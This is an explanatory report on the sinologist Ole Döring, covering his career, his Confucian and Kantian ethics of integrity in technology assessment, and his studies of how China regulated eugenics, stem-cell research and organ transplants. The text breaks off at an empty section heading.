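# Ole Döring on Chinese ethics and the governance of technology and AI

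## Who is Ole Döring, and what has he worked on?

Ole Döring (born 1965) is a German philosopher and sinologist (a scholar of China's language, history and thought). Since the 1990s he has studied how doctors, scientists, philosophers and officials in China argue about the moral limits of medicine and biotechnology, and what rules result. He is a professor at Hunan Normal University in Changsha, China, and has the right to teach philosophy at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany.

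Most of his work belongs to bioethics, the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. Döring has written about these questions in the Chinese setting, including whether laboratories may use human embryos for research, on what terms surgeons may transplant organs, and when hospitals may stop treating a dying patient. The fullest list of his publications, in Freie Universität Berlin's *CV*, has 93 entries up to 2016, and none of the titles mentions artificial intelligence or computing. As far as the public record shows, he has touched on AI only briefly, in a 2021 handout, so anyone who wants to apply his work to AI has to start from his writing on medicine.

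### Kant first, then genetics

Döring studied sinology and philosophy at Tübingen from 1986 to 1990 and then at Göttingen until 1992, where he added Japanese studies. His 1993 Magister thesis (roughly a master's thesis) was titled "The Reach of the Categorical Imperative". The categorical imperative is Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. How far this principle reaches is a difficult question for Döring's later work, which focused on China, a country that many Europeans think has its own ethics.

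He stayed in Göttingen's sinology department until 1996, working on a project that compared what makes a "good argument" in Chinese and in German philosophy. The question matters because if the two traditions had no common standard for arguments, philosophers in either one could describe the other's moral positions but would have no shared ground on which to criticise them. In 1996 he also spent six months as a visiting scholar at Hong Kong University.

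His first long post was at the Institute for Asian Affairs in Hamburg from 1996 to 2002, where he designed, raised money for and ran a series of projects on human genetics and ethics in China. The first book from these projects, published in 1997, covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and the People's Republic. These societies share much of their heritage but have very different political systems, so covering them together makes it hard to speak of "Chinese" ethics as a single thing. In 1998 he published an essay asking whether sinology stood at a crossroads between culturalism and globalisation. Culturalism is the view that culture fixes people's moral beliefs, so that "Chinese" and "Western" ethics differ fundamentally. Döring has argued against versions of this view for most of his career.

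As part of his Hamburg job, Döring spent six months in 1998 on a federal research ministry project about how Germany should modernise its research on East Asia, and he published the recommendations with Anja Osiander in 1999. He also spent much of these years bringing people together. In 1999 he reported on a Sino-German symposium on medical ethics, held in Shanghai that October, and edited a volume on Chinese scientists and responsibility. In 2002 he published two more books on Chinese medical ethics. He co-edited one with Renbiao Chen, and the other, on teaching, was subtitled *Distinguishing Education of Ethics from Moral Preaching*. He also wrote with Chinese colleagues, for instance with He Lin on the protection and exploitation of China's genetic resources.

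### The Bochum research group

In 2000 Döring spent six months at the Ruhr University in Bochum helping to prepare a research group, and he worked in it from 2002 to 2006. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research, paid for the group, whose name translates as "Cross-cultural Bioethics: Preconditions, Opportunities, Problems". Biomedical research, patients, cells and money cross borders, but the people involved may disagree about what is permissible. The group examined whether they disagree because they belong to different cultures or for the same ordinary reasons that neighbours in one town disagree.

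Döring's own part dealt with *Menschenbilder*, conceptions of what a human being is, in China's current bioethical debates. Such conceptions usually go unstated in an argument but strongly affect its conclusion. Two people who agree that killing a human being is wrong can still disagree about embryo research, because one of them counts the embryo as a human being and the other doesn't. Similarly, whether people may sell their organs depends largely on whether they own their bodies as they own a bicycle. Döring and Christian Steineck edited a volume on this question of property in one's own body, which went into a second edition in 2009.

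In the same period, Döring finished his doctoral thesis in 2002, received the degree from Bochum in June 2003, and published the work as a book in 2004. According to the publisher's summary, *Chinas Bioethik Verstehen* ("Understanding China's Bioethics") concludes that, for bioethics, understanding and cooperation across cultural limits are ends in themselves, an answer the publisher calls surprising. The reason given is that every ethics rests on recognising the other person as the sovereign author of ethical ideas, and so as a maker of culture.

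That reverses the culturalist's view that people's morals follow from their culture. If people make their culture, a doctor or an official cannot settle a moral dispute by announcing what "the Chinese" believe, since the Chinese person involved may believe something else. A German ethics adviser can't dismiss a Chinese objection this way either. The position is attractive, but it assumes that recognizing persons as authors is more than a local European, Kantian idea, and a determined culturalist would deny that. Döring's later work on Confucian texts is partly an attempt to answer that objection.

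### BIONET and the Charité

From 2006 to 2009 Döring was back in Hamburg, at the GIGA Institute of Asian Studies, as a senior research fellow and principal investigator in BIONET, a Chinese-European project, funded by the European Commission, on the ethical governance of biomedical research. He helped write the scientific concept and raise the money, sat on the steering committee, coordinated the European and Chinese partners, and did political advisory work through its expert group. In 2009 he edited the project's textbook, *Life Sciences in Translation*.

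Döring and ten others, including the sociologist Nikolas Rose, co-wrote the 2013 article "From global bioethics to ethical governance of biomedical research collaborations" in *Social Science & Medicine*. Ethical governance means the laws, review committees, professional norms and habits that together keep research within moral limits. The term is wider than "regulation", and the difference matters for nearly everything Döring has written since. In a trial of a new stem-cell treatment, for example, a law may require the patient's consent, and a hospital committee may have to approve the plan. But whether the patient understands what she is signing still depends on her doctor, on how that doctor trained, and on what colleagues will tolerate. A country can therefore have good rules and poor ethical governance. Bioethicists in the older sense ask whether the trial is right, while people who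 study governance also ask what would make the hospital behave well day to day.

In 2009 he moved to the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, to lead the Sino-German Network for Public Health and Bioethics (SIGENET). It was based at an institute for the theory, history and ethics of the Chinese life sciences. The network was meant as a platform for German and Chinese scholars from different disciplines to do research and teach. Döring set its agenda, found the funding and managed the team. Freie Universität Berlin's *Curriculum vitae*, a profile from 2015, dates his leadership from 2009 to 2015, but the longer CV still lists him as director in 2016, so it is unclear when the work ended.

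In his Charité post, Döring also taught medical students. He gave a seminar on whether ethics committees can deliver ethical review, and another, for the hospital's reformed medical degree, on healing as a cultural construct. By 2015, according to the University of Kent's *Professor Ole Doring*, his research themes were integrity and adherence in science and medicine, genetic information, care for the elderly, and a curriculum for Chinese philosophy. By then, integrity had become his main theoretical interest. He published three pieces on it in 2015 and 2016, two of them about *cheng* (誠), a Confucian term often translated as sincerity, which Döring reads as integrity.

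### Karlsruhe, Berlin and Changsha

German universities traditionally expect a future professor to complete a habilitation, a second major qualification after the doctorate. Döring completed his in philosophy at KIT in June 2012. His thesis was titled, in translation, "The good order of life as an ethical constant of regulation in the cultural tensions of bioethics: insights from the German-Chinese confrontation". The accompanying lecture proposed doing ethics "with Kant and Confucius", starting from a problem rather than a tradition, and used humaneness as its example. The habilitation made him a *Privatdozent*, a scholar with the right to teach at the university without holding a chair there.

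KIT is relevant here because it has an institute for technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform policy. An assessor looking at genetic screening would ask who will be tested, who will see the results, what parents will do with them, and which of the likely consequences a legislature could still change. In 2013 and 2014 Döring taught seminars at KIT on "good practice" as a cultural construct in German and Chinese thinking about technology, the first of them jointly with the institute. He also contributed chapters to two conference volumes in the field, one in 2014 on how to assess the ethics of stem-cell research and genetic screening in China, and one in 2016 proposing integrity as an indicator in technology assessment. Of his publications up to 2016, these chapters come closest to a general method for judging new technologies,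 though their cases are biomedical too.

From April 2015 to September 2016 he was professor of sinology at Freie Universität Berlin, where he taught nine hours a week. His courses covered a wider range of subjects than his publications. He lectured on Chinese history before 1840 and on the Republic of China, taught premodern Chinese, and ran seminars on population policy, the basic terms of Confucian ethics and the "Asian values" debate after 1989. He also ran seminars on what Chinese science is and how "Chinese philosophy" gets made. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University made him an honorary professor in 2015. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Ole Döring*, he went to the Chinese University of Hong Kong in September 2016 on a fellowship to develop his programme in Chinese philosophy, with a public lecture on what the classics mean today.

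The detailed CV stops in 2016, and his posts over the next few years are hard to document. A June 2021 poster from Salzburg university's China centre, Chinazentrum der PLUS's *Warum es so schwer ist, chinesische Philosophie zu lesen* (2021), for an online talk on why Chinese philosophy is so hard to read, lists his affiliations as Karlsruhe and Hunan Normal University. That fits with Table.Media's *Ole Doering* (2023), a short press profile from March 2023, when he had been a professor in Changsha for two years. He had already been a visiting professor at Hunan Normal University in 2004.

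His present posts are reasonably certain, though some details are not. An undated entry in a directory of Asia researchers, *Ole Döring, Prof. Dr*, lists him as full professor of comparative studies at Hunan Normal University and as *Privatdozent* for the philosophy of culture and technology at KIT. KIT's staff page, *Privatdozent Dr. phil. Ole Döring*, confirms the second post. The directory places him at KIT's "ITZ", the Institute of Technology Futures, whose board of directors includes a member of KIT's philosophy department. The most recent dated source for these posts is the profile of March 2023. KIT's staff page lists no publications, and no public list has turned up that continues the CV's list from 2017 to 2026, so this report has to rely on individual talks, interviews and articles for his later views.

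Döring did his main work on China's biotechnology rules while he held posts in Germany, largely with German and European public money. He made his comments of the 2020s while holding a chair at a Chinese public university. Readers may want to weigh the two periods differently for that reason, though the Chinese post doesn't make his later comments wrong, and living in Changsha presumably teaches him things he could not have learned in Hamburg.

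### Who reads him and who asks his advice

Döring has written for specialists in several fields. Seven of the 22 journal articles in his CV appeared in *China aktuell*, a German journal on current Chinese affairs. Others appeared in journals for readers with no special interest in China. In 2003, *Nature Reviews Genetics* published his article on China's struggle for practical regulations in medical ethics, and in 2004 the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* published one on why Chinese researchers were themselves pushing for biomedical rules. He also reads and publishes in Chinese. The directory entry rates his Chinese as "good", below his English.

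The general public knew Döring mostly through his newspaper essays. His CV lists sixteen in the German and Swiss press between 1999 and 2016, in papers such as *Die Zeit*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. Twelve are about medicine or biotechnology, all from 2000 to 2008, when cloning and stem cells were front-page news. Although he objected to German clichés about China, he did not make his name by defending Chinese laboratories. The headlines are blunt. One from 2002 refers to "dubious sources" of stem cells in China, and one from 2008 is a complaint that politics and law have left European doctors and scientists alone, with no idea what they are getting into in China. Editors often write headlines, so the tone may not be all his.

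Döring wrote reference works for policy readers, including a sixty-page survey of embryo research in China for a German series of expert reports on bioethics, the China chapter in a legal comparison of how countries protect embryos outside the womb, and a piece on Chinese education and research for the Federal Agency for Civic Education. In 2007 he joined a working group on international aspects of bioethics in UNESCO's German section. Companies also consulted him. In 2001 he reviewed China's prospects as a biomedical hub for a consultation by the drug maker Aventis. A year later he wrote in Novo Nordisk's sustainability report about the dilemma of how to respect other cultures' beliefs about stem-cell research and still stay competitive in the race against diabetes. Novo Nordisk makes insulin, so it had an obvious stake in the question.

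In 2000, the National Human Genome Center in Shanghai made Döring its foreign adviser for bioethics, in a project on the ethical, legal and social implications of genome research. Dalian Medical University appointed him a special academic adviser in 2001. In 2009, he became the first European to receive an award from the Dalian journal *Yixue yu Zhexue* ("Medicine and Philosophy") for contributions to medical ethics in China. The award means a little less than it seems to, because he had been one of the journal's co-editors since 2004. The Shanghai appointment is more significant because it shows that a leading genome centre wanted a foreign ethicist available to advise it while China was racing to catch up in genetics, although nothing in the public record shows how often it took his advice.

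## How does Döring use Confucian and Kantian ethics to judge technology?

In his general work on how to judge technologies, Döring looks at the integrity of the people and organisations behind them, drawing his idea of integrity from both Confucius and Kant. Combining the two fits what he said in the Table.Media profile of March 2023, that basic moral assumptions in China do not differ seriously from European ones and that the two sides differ in how they make and apply law. On this view, a German ethicist who hears of a Chinese clinic selling an unproven treatment should look at licensing and enforcement before Confucius's teachings about the body.

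### The case against culturalism

Döring had been working on this question for 25 years by then. He wrote the essay "Zwischen Kulturalismus und Globalisierung" ("Between Culturalism and Globalisation") in 1998 for a volume on German-language China studies, and a Chinese translation followed in 2005. In 1998 he also published an article on "Asian values" in economics and technology, which he called a commonplace that needed testing. Politicians such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew had used the phrase to claim that Asians put family and order ahead of individual rights. His 2006 article "A Confucian Asian Ethos?" dealt with the essentials of East Asian bioethical culture. These titles show what he was asking, but not how he argued in each piece.

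*Introducing a 'Thin Theory' for Cross-Cultural Hermeneutics in Medical Ethics* appeared in between, in 2001. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. Philosophers usually call a theory "thin" when it assumes very little about what is good, so that people who disagree about much else can still accept it.

Heiner Roetz, a Bochum sinologist for whom Döring co-edited a volume of essays in 2015, gives the clearest version of the argument against culturalism. His *The End of Ethical Universalism?* addresses the common claim that "Christian" Western culture leads to strict rules on embryo research and "Confucian" Chinese culture to permissive ones. Roetz replies that the content of a culture has always been open to interpretation and debate. So anyone who cites "Chinese culture" in favour of embryo research has chosen one interpretation and has to defend that choice. This fits Döring's view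 that people create their own culture.

Roetz's point is a good objection to anyone who claims to speak for a whole culture, but it doesn't refute Döring's 2023 claim. People in China and Germany may disagree among themselves about embryos while the usual view still differs between the two countries. Surveys could help settle whether it does. Law is also less separate from morals than it sounds, because how a government makes law depends partly on what its officials think they owe the people who live under it, which is a moral belief.

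Culture still matters to Döring. He subtitled his 2004 book as a study in "culturally enlightened" bioethics, and according to the publisher's summary of his findings, Europeans who study Chinese bioethics learn at least as much about themselves as about China. Jecker and Chung also draw on Confucius, but their *Lessons from "li"* (2026) starts from value pluralism, the existence of many competing values, and sets Confucian approaches beside those more common in the West.

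### *Cheng* as integrity

The philosopher Chenyang Li traces the translation of *cheng* as "sincerity" to James Legge, one of the earliest Western scholars to interpret the term. Legge treated it mainly as a matter of ethics and psychology. Ivanhoe (1998), in *Cheng*, defines it more broadly as primarily the fulfilment of a thing's true nature, which in a human being means the authentic realisation of that nature.

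Döring's reading seems closer to Ivanhoe's. In his 2013 inaugural lecture at KIT, according to the title listed by Freie Universität Berlin, he asked whether we can learn from Confucius about "integrity through responsibility" in medicine and research. In 2015 he contributed an essay whose title means roughly "*Cheng* as the coherent whole of integrity" to *Auf Augenhöhe*, a volume for Roetz that he co-edited. The German word translated here as "coherent", *stimmig*, describes a whole whose parts fit together.

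In *The Confucian Concept of “Cheng” (Integrity) in Relation to Publicity and Justice*, Döring (2016) starts with a person who wants to become a *junzi*, an "accomplished person". For her, *cheng* is a rule of self-cultivation and a guide to teleological judgement, or judgement about purposes. The word can also describe how such a person behaves, which is the visible result of her effort.

Next, Döring connects everything a person does, inwardly and outwardly, to two Confucian standards, *ren* (humaneness) and *yi* (righteousness). These standards matter because sincerity alone is a weak virtue. A scientist who admits she works only for money is sincere, but she would still have to show that her work is humane and right.

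Döring's last step leads from the person to society. He places *cheng* where intention meets practice. *Shen qi du*, which he translates as "introspective self-attention" and others as watchfulness over oneself when alone, is on the inner side. Publicity and justice, which concern the person's role in society, are on the outer side. He concludes that *cheng* is compatible with an ethics of maxims (the rules on which a person acts) in which publicity and justice indicate whether a maxim is acceptable.

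Both *cheng* and *shen qi du* appear in the *Daxue* (大學), or "Great Learning", a short Confucian classic on self-cultivation and good order. In its famous chain of steps, whoever wants to bring peace to the world must first order the state, before that the family, and before that cultivate himself. Self-cultivation requires him to set his heart right, make his intentions *cheng*, extend his knowledge and investigate things. The passage on intentions is about self-deception. A petty man does all kinds of wrong when he is alone and tries to hide it when he meets a better man, but others see through him as if they saw his lungs and liver.

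In *A cultural comparison of the developmental ethics in the Daxue* (2006), Döring compared this classic with Christian ideas of moral learning, and in 2010 he taught a seminar at Bochum on how to read it today. The word "developmental" suits the chain, in which public order starts with the slow improvement of individual people. Döring returns to this idea in his work on technology, where he describes integrity as a programme of professional self-cultivation.

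The place of *zhengming* (正名) in Döring's work is less clear. It is the Confucian demand to make names right, so that whoever holds a role acts as the role requires. In the *Analects*, his collected sayings, Confucius says he would make names right first if a ruler gave him a state to govern. By this standard, an ethics committee that never examines a research plan doesn't deserve its name. The idea would be compatible with *cheng*, since Döring also relates integrity to a person's role in society. However, none of his publication titles up to 2016 mentions *zhengming*, and he does not use the term in the abstract on *cheng*, so there is little reason to treat it as central to his method in those years.

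### Kant with Confucius

Döring compared Kant and Confucius on humaneness in his 2012 habilitation lecture. Its title doesn't show how he did so, but the two thinkers' common ground is well known. When a disciple asks about *ren* (humaneness), Confucius tells him, among other things, not to do to others what he would not want himself. Kant held that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means. Both principles forbid a doctor from tricking a patient into a drug trial.

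The two principles are still not the same, and Kant disliked the kind of rule that Confucius gave. In a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he objected that a criminal could use it against the judge, who wouldn't want to go to prison either. So similar sayings alone don't show that the two principles agree.

Döring's proposal in the lecture to start from a problem helps with this, because the two sources can then contribute different things. *Die Peripherie im Denken* (Döring, 2005), an essay on ethics under globalisation, opens with two quotations. The political theorist Hannah Arendt writes that people lose their human rights first of all by losing the place in the world that gives their opinions weight and their actions effect. The Confucian philosopher Mencius teaches that whoever extends his kindness to others can protect the whole world, and whoever doesn't cannot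 protect even his wife and child. The quotations bear on the same problem, but neither is a translation of the other, since Arendt is concerned with the person whom others shut out and Mencius with whether a person reaches out.

The abstract on *cheng* suggests what each tradition contributes to judging conduct. Kant contributes the test of publicity, set out in *Perpetual Peace*: an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person's maxim could not survive being public. The Confucian texts describe how a person becomes someone who really acts on the maxim she announces. Döring doesn't draw this distinction explicitly in the abstract, but it would mean that the Chinese sources can add a method of training even if Chinese and Europeans share a moral core.

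In *Teaching Medical Ethics in China*, an early work, Döring observes that medical ethicists focus on theoretical problems, such as moral principles or the status of the unborn, and that this focus can seem impractical when the question is what qualifies a doctor for her work. Kant also wrote at length about virtue and self-examination, so Confucius adds less to Kant on these subjects than one might think.

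Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, gives Chinese sources a larger role than Döring does. His 2012 paper "Dao, Harmony and Personhood" proposes a Confucian ethics of technology as an alternative to the Western accounts that dominate the field. If harmony between people is itself a standard, one could object to a device that violates nobody's rights but leaves family members with less to do with each other. Döring would find that objection harder to justify because he looks for tests that both traditions can accept. His approach gives Chinese and German critics a shared standard, but it also raises the question of how much his proposal would change without its Confucian terms.

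### Integrity as an indicator

Döring applied these ideas to technology in "Integrity as an Indicator in Technology Assessment", which he presented at a conference in Berlin in February 2015. The conference was the last event of a European project on policy advice about science and technology, according to ITAS's *PACITA conference proceedings published* (2016).

Technology assessors use indicators as signs of something they can't observe as a whole. *Indicators in Technology Assessment*, Boavida and Böschen's paper on the panel where Döring spoke, explains why the choice of indicators matters. In debates about regulating chemicals, people used to look at damage, with toxicity as an indicator. From the 2000s they also considered how long a substance persists and whether it builds up in living things, which drew attention to possible harm before anyone had shown damage. Numbers can also mislead,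 and the paper cites the economist Christopher Freeman's observation that the Soviet Union's greater commitment to research and development did not guarantee successful innovation.

Döring wants assessors to rely less on quantitative or formalistic indicators and more on qualitative ones, including integrity. As Boavida and Böschen summarise his proposal, the integrity indicator should identify "secondary interests" in science, such as ideology, administration, commerce or utility. The aim is to rehabilitate science and avoid its alienation, presumably from the search for knowledge. Utility is surprising here, since most people want technology to be useful, but Döring may mean that usefulness should not become the only reason for doing research.

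Quality assurance is the routine by which an organisation checks its own work. A hospital, for example, can check whether its staff followed a procedure without learning why they did so. Döring extends quality assurance to people's motives and to the way the organisation works, and connects the two through a "professional program for self-cultivation". This is close to the idea of the *Daxue*, expressed in the language of management. He adds that it should operate under "adherence-based governance". Medicine distinguishes adherent patients, who have agreed to their treatment, from compliant patients, who take their pills because the doctor told them to. If Döring means the word in this sense, staff in a well-governed laboratory would follow the rules because they accept the reasons for them.

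The paper's example is a continuing study of how people in Europe and China govern ethical and quality requirements in biotechnology and health research. Döring developed it with Chinese and European collaborators as part of a comparison of Confucian and Kantian ethics that had begun two decades earlier. Such collaborations are a sensible setting for studying integrity, because partners can meet each other's formal requirements without knowing much about each other's motives. He presents the result as a framework and the outline of a research programme, so it does not provide a finished scale for scoring laboratories.

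### Can an outsider check integrity?

Boavida and Böschen distinguish an indicator from its criteria, which are the values behind choosing it, and its observables, which are the methods for testing it. Two other speakers on the panel, Arnim von Gleich and Bernd Giese, had proposed early signs of hazard such as the quantity produced and persistence in the environment, and it is fairly clear how to observe these. Döring has plenty of criteria for integrity, but motives can't be sampled, so observables are much harder to find.

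Part of Döring's answer is that assessors should define quality in advance and treat science as a process, in an open discussion across disciplines that uses both qualitative judgement and empirical measurement. They would then study how the research is done instead of trying to work out what a scientist is thinking. Publicity also helps, because outsiders can compare the reasons an organisation gives in public with what it does, but only if someone is free to make the comparison and publish it.

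According to the Confucian *Daxue*, what is truly inside a person will show on the outside. Kant was more pessimistic, and thought that people cannot be certain even of their own motives. Kant's view seems closer to the truth about large organisations, which employ professionals to make their motives look good.

*Sincerity as a civic virtue* (2022), which compares *cheng* with modern political thought, criticises John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas for not specifying whether sincerity is a one-way or a two-way requirement. The question also matters for technology assessment. If scientists have to be open about their motives, the ministry or company that commissions the assessment should be too. Otherwise an indicator of integrity becomes a way for the powerful to grade everyone else. Boavida and Böschen warn that the systematic use of indicators can impose moral behaviour on people who silently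 absorb the values built into the indicators. An indicator of integrity seems more likely to do this than a count of patents.

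## What did Döring find in China's regulation of biotechnology?

Between 1998 and 2006, Döring studied how China regulated reproductive health, stem cells, embryo research and organ transplants. He found that China was producing rules quickly and that scientists were often the ones asking for them. Hardly anyone independent could check whether laboratories and hospitals followed the rules.

### The health law and "eugenics"

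In October 1994 China's legislature passed a law on the health of mothers and infants, which took effect in June 1995. As Borchard (1996) explains in *Das „Gesetz der VR China zum Gesundheitsschutz von Mutter und Kleinkind“*, the law's 39 articles mainly codify medical examinations, abortions and sterilisations with the eugenic aim of improving the population's heredity, although its title suggests ordinary health care. The law centres on examinations before marriage and during pregnancy.

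The law became an international issue in August 1998, when geneticists held their world congress in Beijing and some foreign colleagues stayed away in protest. Döring wrote *„Eugenik“ und Verantwortung* that year to find a position between "moral boycott" and "ethical dialogue". He discussed the power that the law's category of "serious diseases" gives to doctors, and whether culture is the key to understanding the law. He also discussed the law's English translation, which matters because translators tend to render *yousheng*, literally "good birth", as "eugenics". Döring later called that translation only half right, because by then the programme had come to mean little more than better health.

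In *Eugenics and China* (1998), Döring asked foreign critics to be careful about whom they addressed and to make sure their comments were justified. He argued that ethics was not mature enough anywhere to entitle anyone to reject outright eugenics in general or Chinese medical policy in particular. His request is fair, but his argument is weaker, because nobody needs a mature theory of ethics to object to the 1994 law, which allowed a couple with a serious hereditary disease to marry only after agreeing to contraception or sterilisation.

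By 2004 Döring was more worried about what parents would do without being told to. He saw China moving from conventional to "liberal" eugenics, in which couples do the selecting themselves. The state allowed most of them one child, their families expected an heir, preferably a son, and clinics offered more and more tests. Companies were interested too, and one that Döring quoted in 2002 was developing genetic tests with the state family planning commission. Its project description gave the number of foetuses "awaiting" prenatal examination as 9.8 million.

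### Where the stem cells came from

Embryonic stem cells come from very early embryos and can develop into many kinds of tissue. In early 2002, Germany had just decided to allow imports of stem cell lines. In *Entwicklung und Ethik* (2002), Döring asked what German laboratories would get if they bought lines from China. He spent that winter interviewing Chinese geneticists, stem cell researchers and ethicists.

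The researchers couldn't tell Döring reliably where the cells came from. Yang Huanming, who directed the genome centre in Beijing, believed that most came from aborted foetuses. Li Lingsong, who ran a stem cell centre at Peking University, thought researchers mainly used nuclear transfer (moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg), but was vague about sources. Part of the problem was that the same researchers were responsible for protecting patients and for obtaining the material. Once embryonic tissue reached the market, nobody could trace it back to an abortion, a fertility clinic or a donation. Chinese observers agreed that the women's consent was almost impossible to prove, and that hardly anyone cared about it.

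The interviews are good evidence that the cells were hard to trace, because if the people running the field didn't know where the cells came from, a German buyer had little chance of finding out. But there were too few interviews to show how often consent was missing.

In March 1998 China's health minister banned all research on cloning humans. Scientists in Guangzhou nevertheless put the nucleus of a seven-year-old boy's skin cell into a rabbit's egg, and repeated the procedure more than 100 times in 2001. Döring wrote that none of the people involved seemed to have known the law. In December 2001 the state news agency reported the first five licences for institutes in reproductive technology, though the country had up to 500 known facilities.

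The cloning ban was also changing. In late November 2001 the government condemned all human cloning, and a day later the health ministry announced that it would allow research on embryonic stem cells for treating disease, "under strict control". Döring concluded that the ban now covered only cloning meant to produce a child. He objected that this approach relies on a good medical purpose and skips the question of whether the act itself is permissible. He thought the approach was clearly strategic, since by staying close to liberal rules such as England's, Chinese laboratories could show foreign partners that they were reliable.

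Döring criticized Germany at least as harshly. Yang told him that the German position sounded like making it illegal to kill a German pig but legal to eat imported pork. Döring himself objected that Germany would permit a practice because it didn't know whether the practice was acceptable, and that it had no way to tell clean stem cell lines from dubious ones. He wanted Germany to bring China in as a partner before the import rule became law.

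### Why scientists asked for rules

Döring found that much of the pressure for regulation came from scientists themselves. Li Lingsong wanted nationwide regulation and legal supervision of stem cell work because it would make collaboration easier. Döring judged that most of the younger biotechnologists had little interest in ethics but strongly valued technical standards and legal certainty. He warned that this was more about formalities than substance.

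The best example is in *Zwischen moralischem Rubikon und rechtlichem Limes* (2004). The embryologist Sheng Huizhen had worked at the National Institutes of Health in the United States, and returned to China in 2001 to do research that American law kept her from doing there. She immediately pressed for guidelines, and a group of ethicists at the national genome centre in Shanghai drafted them. Their draft allowed scientists to fuse human cell nuclei with rabbit eggs. A rival draft from Beijing, mainly by ethicists and social scientists, prohibited it. Shanghai's government recognised the local draft, and researchers then used it to certify their work as ethically sound when they published. (As the Shanghai centre's foreign adviser, Döring was not a complete outsider to this story.)

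Döring's *Chinese Researchers Promote Biomedical Regulations* (2004) covers five years of growing efforts to regulate genetics, stem cells, cloning and reproductive medicine, and focuses on the motives behind them. Recognised journals wanted proof of consent and proper procedure, which scientists could not provide without rules. That is a respectable reason to want regulation, but it also gives researchers a reason to write rules that fit the experiments they already plan. Döring noted that experts had a monopoly on shaping the rules, and conflicts of interest in doing so, because there was no competent independent oversight.

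Some of the people pushing for rules had little to gain commercially. In Eubios Ethics Institute's *Discussion on Stem Cell Research*, a Chinese ethicist, Dr Wang, recalls that colleagues had sent guidelines to the ministries a year earlier and were still waiting: "We feel somewhat angry now." Lu Guangxiu, who ran a fertility clinic in Changsha, had written her own rules before the state did. Her staff counselled couples, obtained formal consent and implanted no more than two embryos at the first attempt. She then played a leading part in the consultations on the national rules for reproductive medicine.

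Consent was the hardest part of regulating biotechnology in China, and Döring (2003) paid particular attention to it in his *Nature Reviews Genetics* article. He also described why China's position was unusual. Every country has to update its bioethics, but China was simultaneously reforming its economy, institutions and education and adopting international legal and technical standards.

### Two boundaries for the embryo

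By 2004 China had national rules, and Döring translated two sets of them into German. The health ministry issued the first, on fertility treatment, in July 2003. It banned surrogacy, trade in eggs and sperm, and the selection of a child's sex without a medical reason, and it required clinics to set up ethics committees. The second, in force from January 2004, covered research on embryonic stem cells. Scientists could use surplus embryos from fertility treatment, donated foetal tissue and embryos made by nuclear transfer, but could not grow an embryo beyond 14 days or implant one used in research.

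The stem cell rules kept most of the prohibitions in the draft of October 2001, which Döring had also translated, but dropped the means of checking compliance. The draft would have required institutes to get a ministry's approval before starting, train their staff in ethics, report every year and accept inspection at any time. The final text contains none of these requirements. It leaves each institution to write its own detailed rules and gives two ministries the general task of implementation.

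Döring argued that China did have moral limits on biotechnology, though foreign readers often supposed otherwise. Some Chinese scientists had encouraged that belief, including one who wrote in *Nature* that there were fewer moral objections to using embryonic stem cells in Chinese culture than in many Western countries. Döring described two boundaries. The moral one, which he called a "Rubicon", is the womb, where nobody may implant an embryo after altering its natural constitution. The legal one, which he called a "limes" after the Roman frontier, is birth, when a human being becomes a social being with full legal protection. In between, opinions differed widely. Sheng dated human life from fertilisation, close to conservative views in Europe, while Lu regarded the embryo in its first two weeks as tissue.

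Döring also reported a Confucian-inspired argument among Chinese ethicists, who ask who is entitled to judge an embryo's status before asking what that status is. According to this argument, a researcher whose only interest is science has no relationship with the embryo, so she should leave the moral judgement to the parents, who do. This is a useful check on arrogant experts, but it also places a heavy burden on the parents. Döring conceded that it presupposes education, civic independence and strong communities, which was unrealistic for China at the time.

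Döring found little in China that could protect the embryo in practice. The country had no independent review boards, no developed civil society, and nothing like a church that could compete with the Communist Party on moral questions. The Party itself had shown no interest until recently. The ministries had some power through research money and licences, and scandals also helped. In 2003 it became known that a fertility team from New York had worked with colleagues in Guangzhou to implant embryos made by nuclear transfer, a procedure barred in the United States, and that the foetuses had died. Critics accused the team of exploiting the gap between the two countries' rules. Döring thought that no ethical, cultural or legal grounds could justify using China's weak institutions as a "locational advantage".

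### Organs and the grey market

China's first detailed regulations on organ transplants took effect on 1 July 2006, and Döring analysed them the same month in *Steering between Humanitarian Medicine and the Commodity Market* (2006). Until then, surgeons had worked in a legal grey area with far too few organs. About 1.5 million patients had kidney failure, but surgeons transplanted 5,561 kidneys in 2001. A kidney transplant cost about 50,000 yuan in a Shanghai hospital, while a kidney alone could fetch up to three times as much on the black market. People advertised their kidneys on hospital walls and toilet doors, leaving a mobile number.

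Hospitals depended almost entirely on their own income, so they had a reason to favour patients who could pay. Around 500 were listed as performing liver transplants, compared with about 100 in the United States, and some flew in surgeons for short assignments but could not care for the patients properly. In response, the new regulations, which had 47 articles, banned the sale of organs, required hospitals to register and required an ethics committee's approval for every transplant.

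Döring called this a significant step towards international standards, but found two weak points. The regulations didn't limit where organs could come from, so they didn't exclude prisoners. The article on consent also required written agreement from donors "or their relatives", including for executed criminals. He thought this made it unclear whose will counts. Still, he thought family consent could be an extra safeguard for a vulnerable donor, provided the relatives want only what is good for the donor.

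Döring reported the health ministry's claim that executed prisoners supplied only a small number of organs. He also reported accusations that organs were harvested from members of the Falun Gong movement, and noted that American diplomats had visited the site of one alleged camp and found no supporting evidence. Just as he finished the article, two Canadian lawyers, David Matas and David Kilgour, published a longer report, and he added that its evidence seemed overwhelming for "at least the gist" of the accusations. That was a strong statement about a document he had only just received. Huang Jiefu, the vice-minister whom Döring quotes, later undermined the ministry's claim by acknowledging publicly that most organs from deceased donors had come from executed prisoners.

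Döring thought scandals and bad administration were a likelier cause of the donor shortage than traditional Chinese beliefs about keeping the body whole, which was the explanation people often gave. At one Beijing hospital, 52% of registered donors could not be traced when they died. Anyone who wanted to register had to find the right office unaided and get all their close relatives to sign. He concluded that the effect of the regulations would depend on whether doctors complied and on how hospitals trained and chose their ethics committees, and that for the time being it remained "at the level of political intent".

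### What BIONET added

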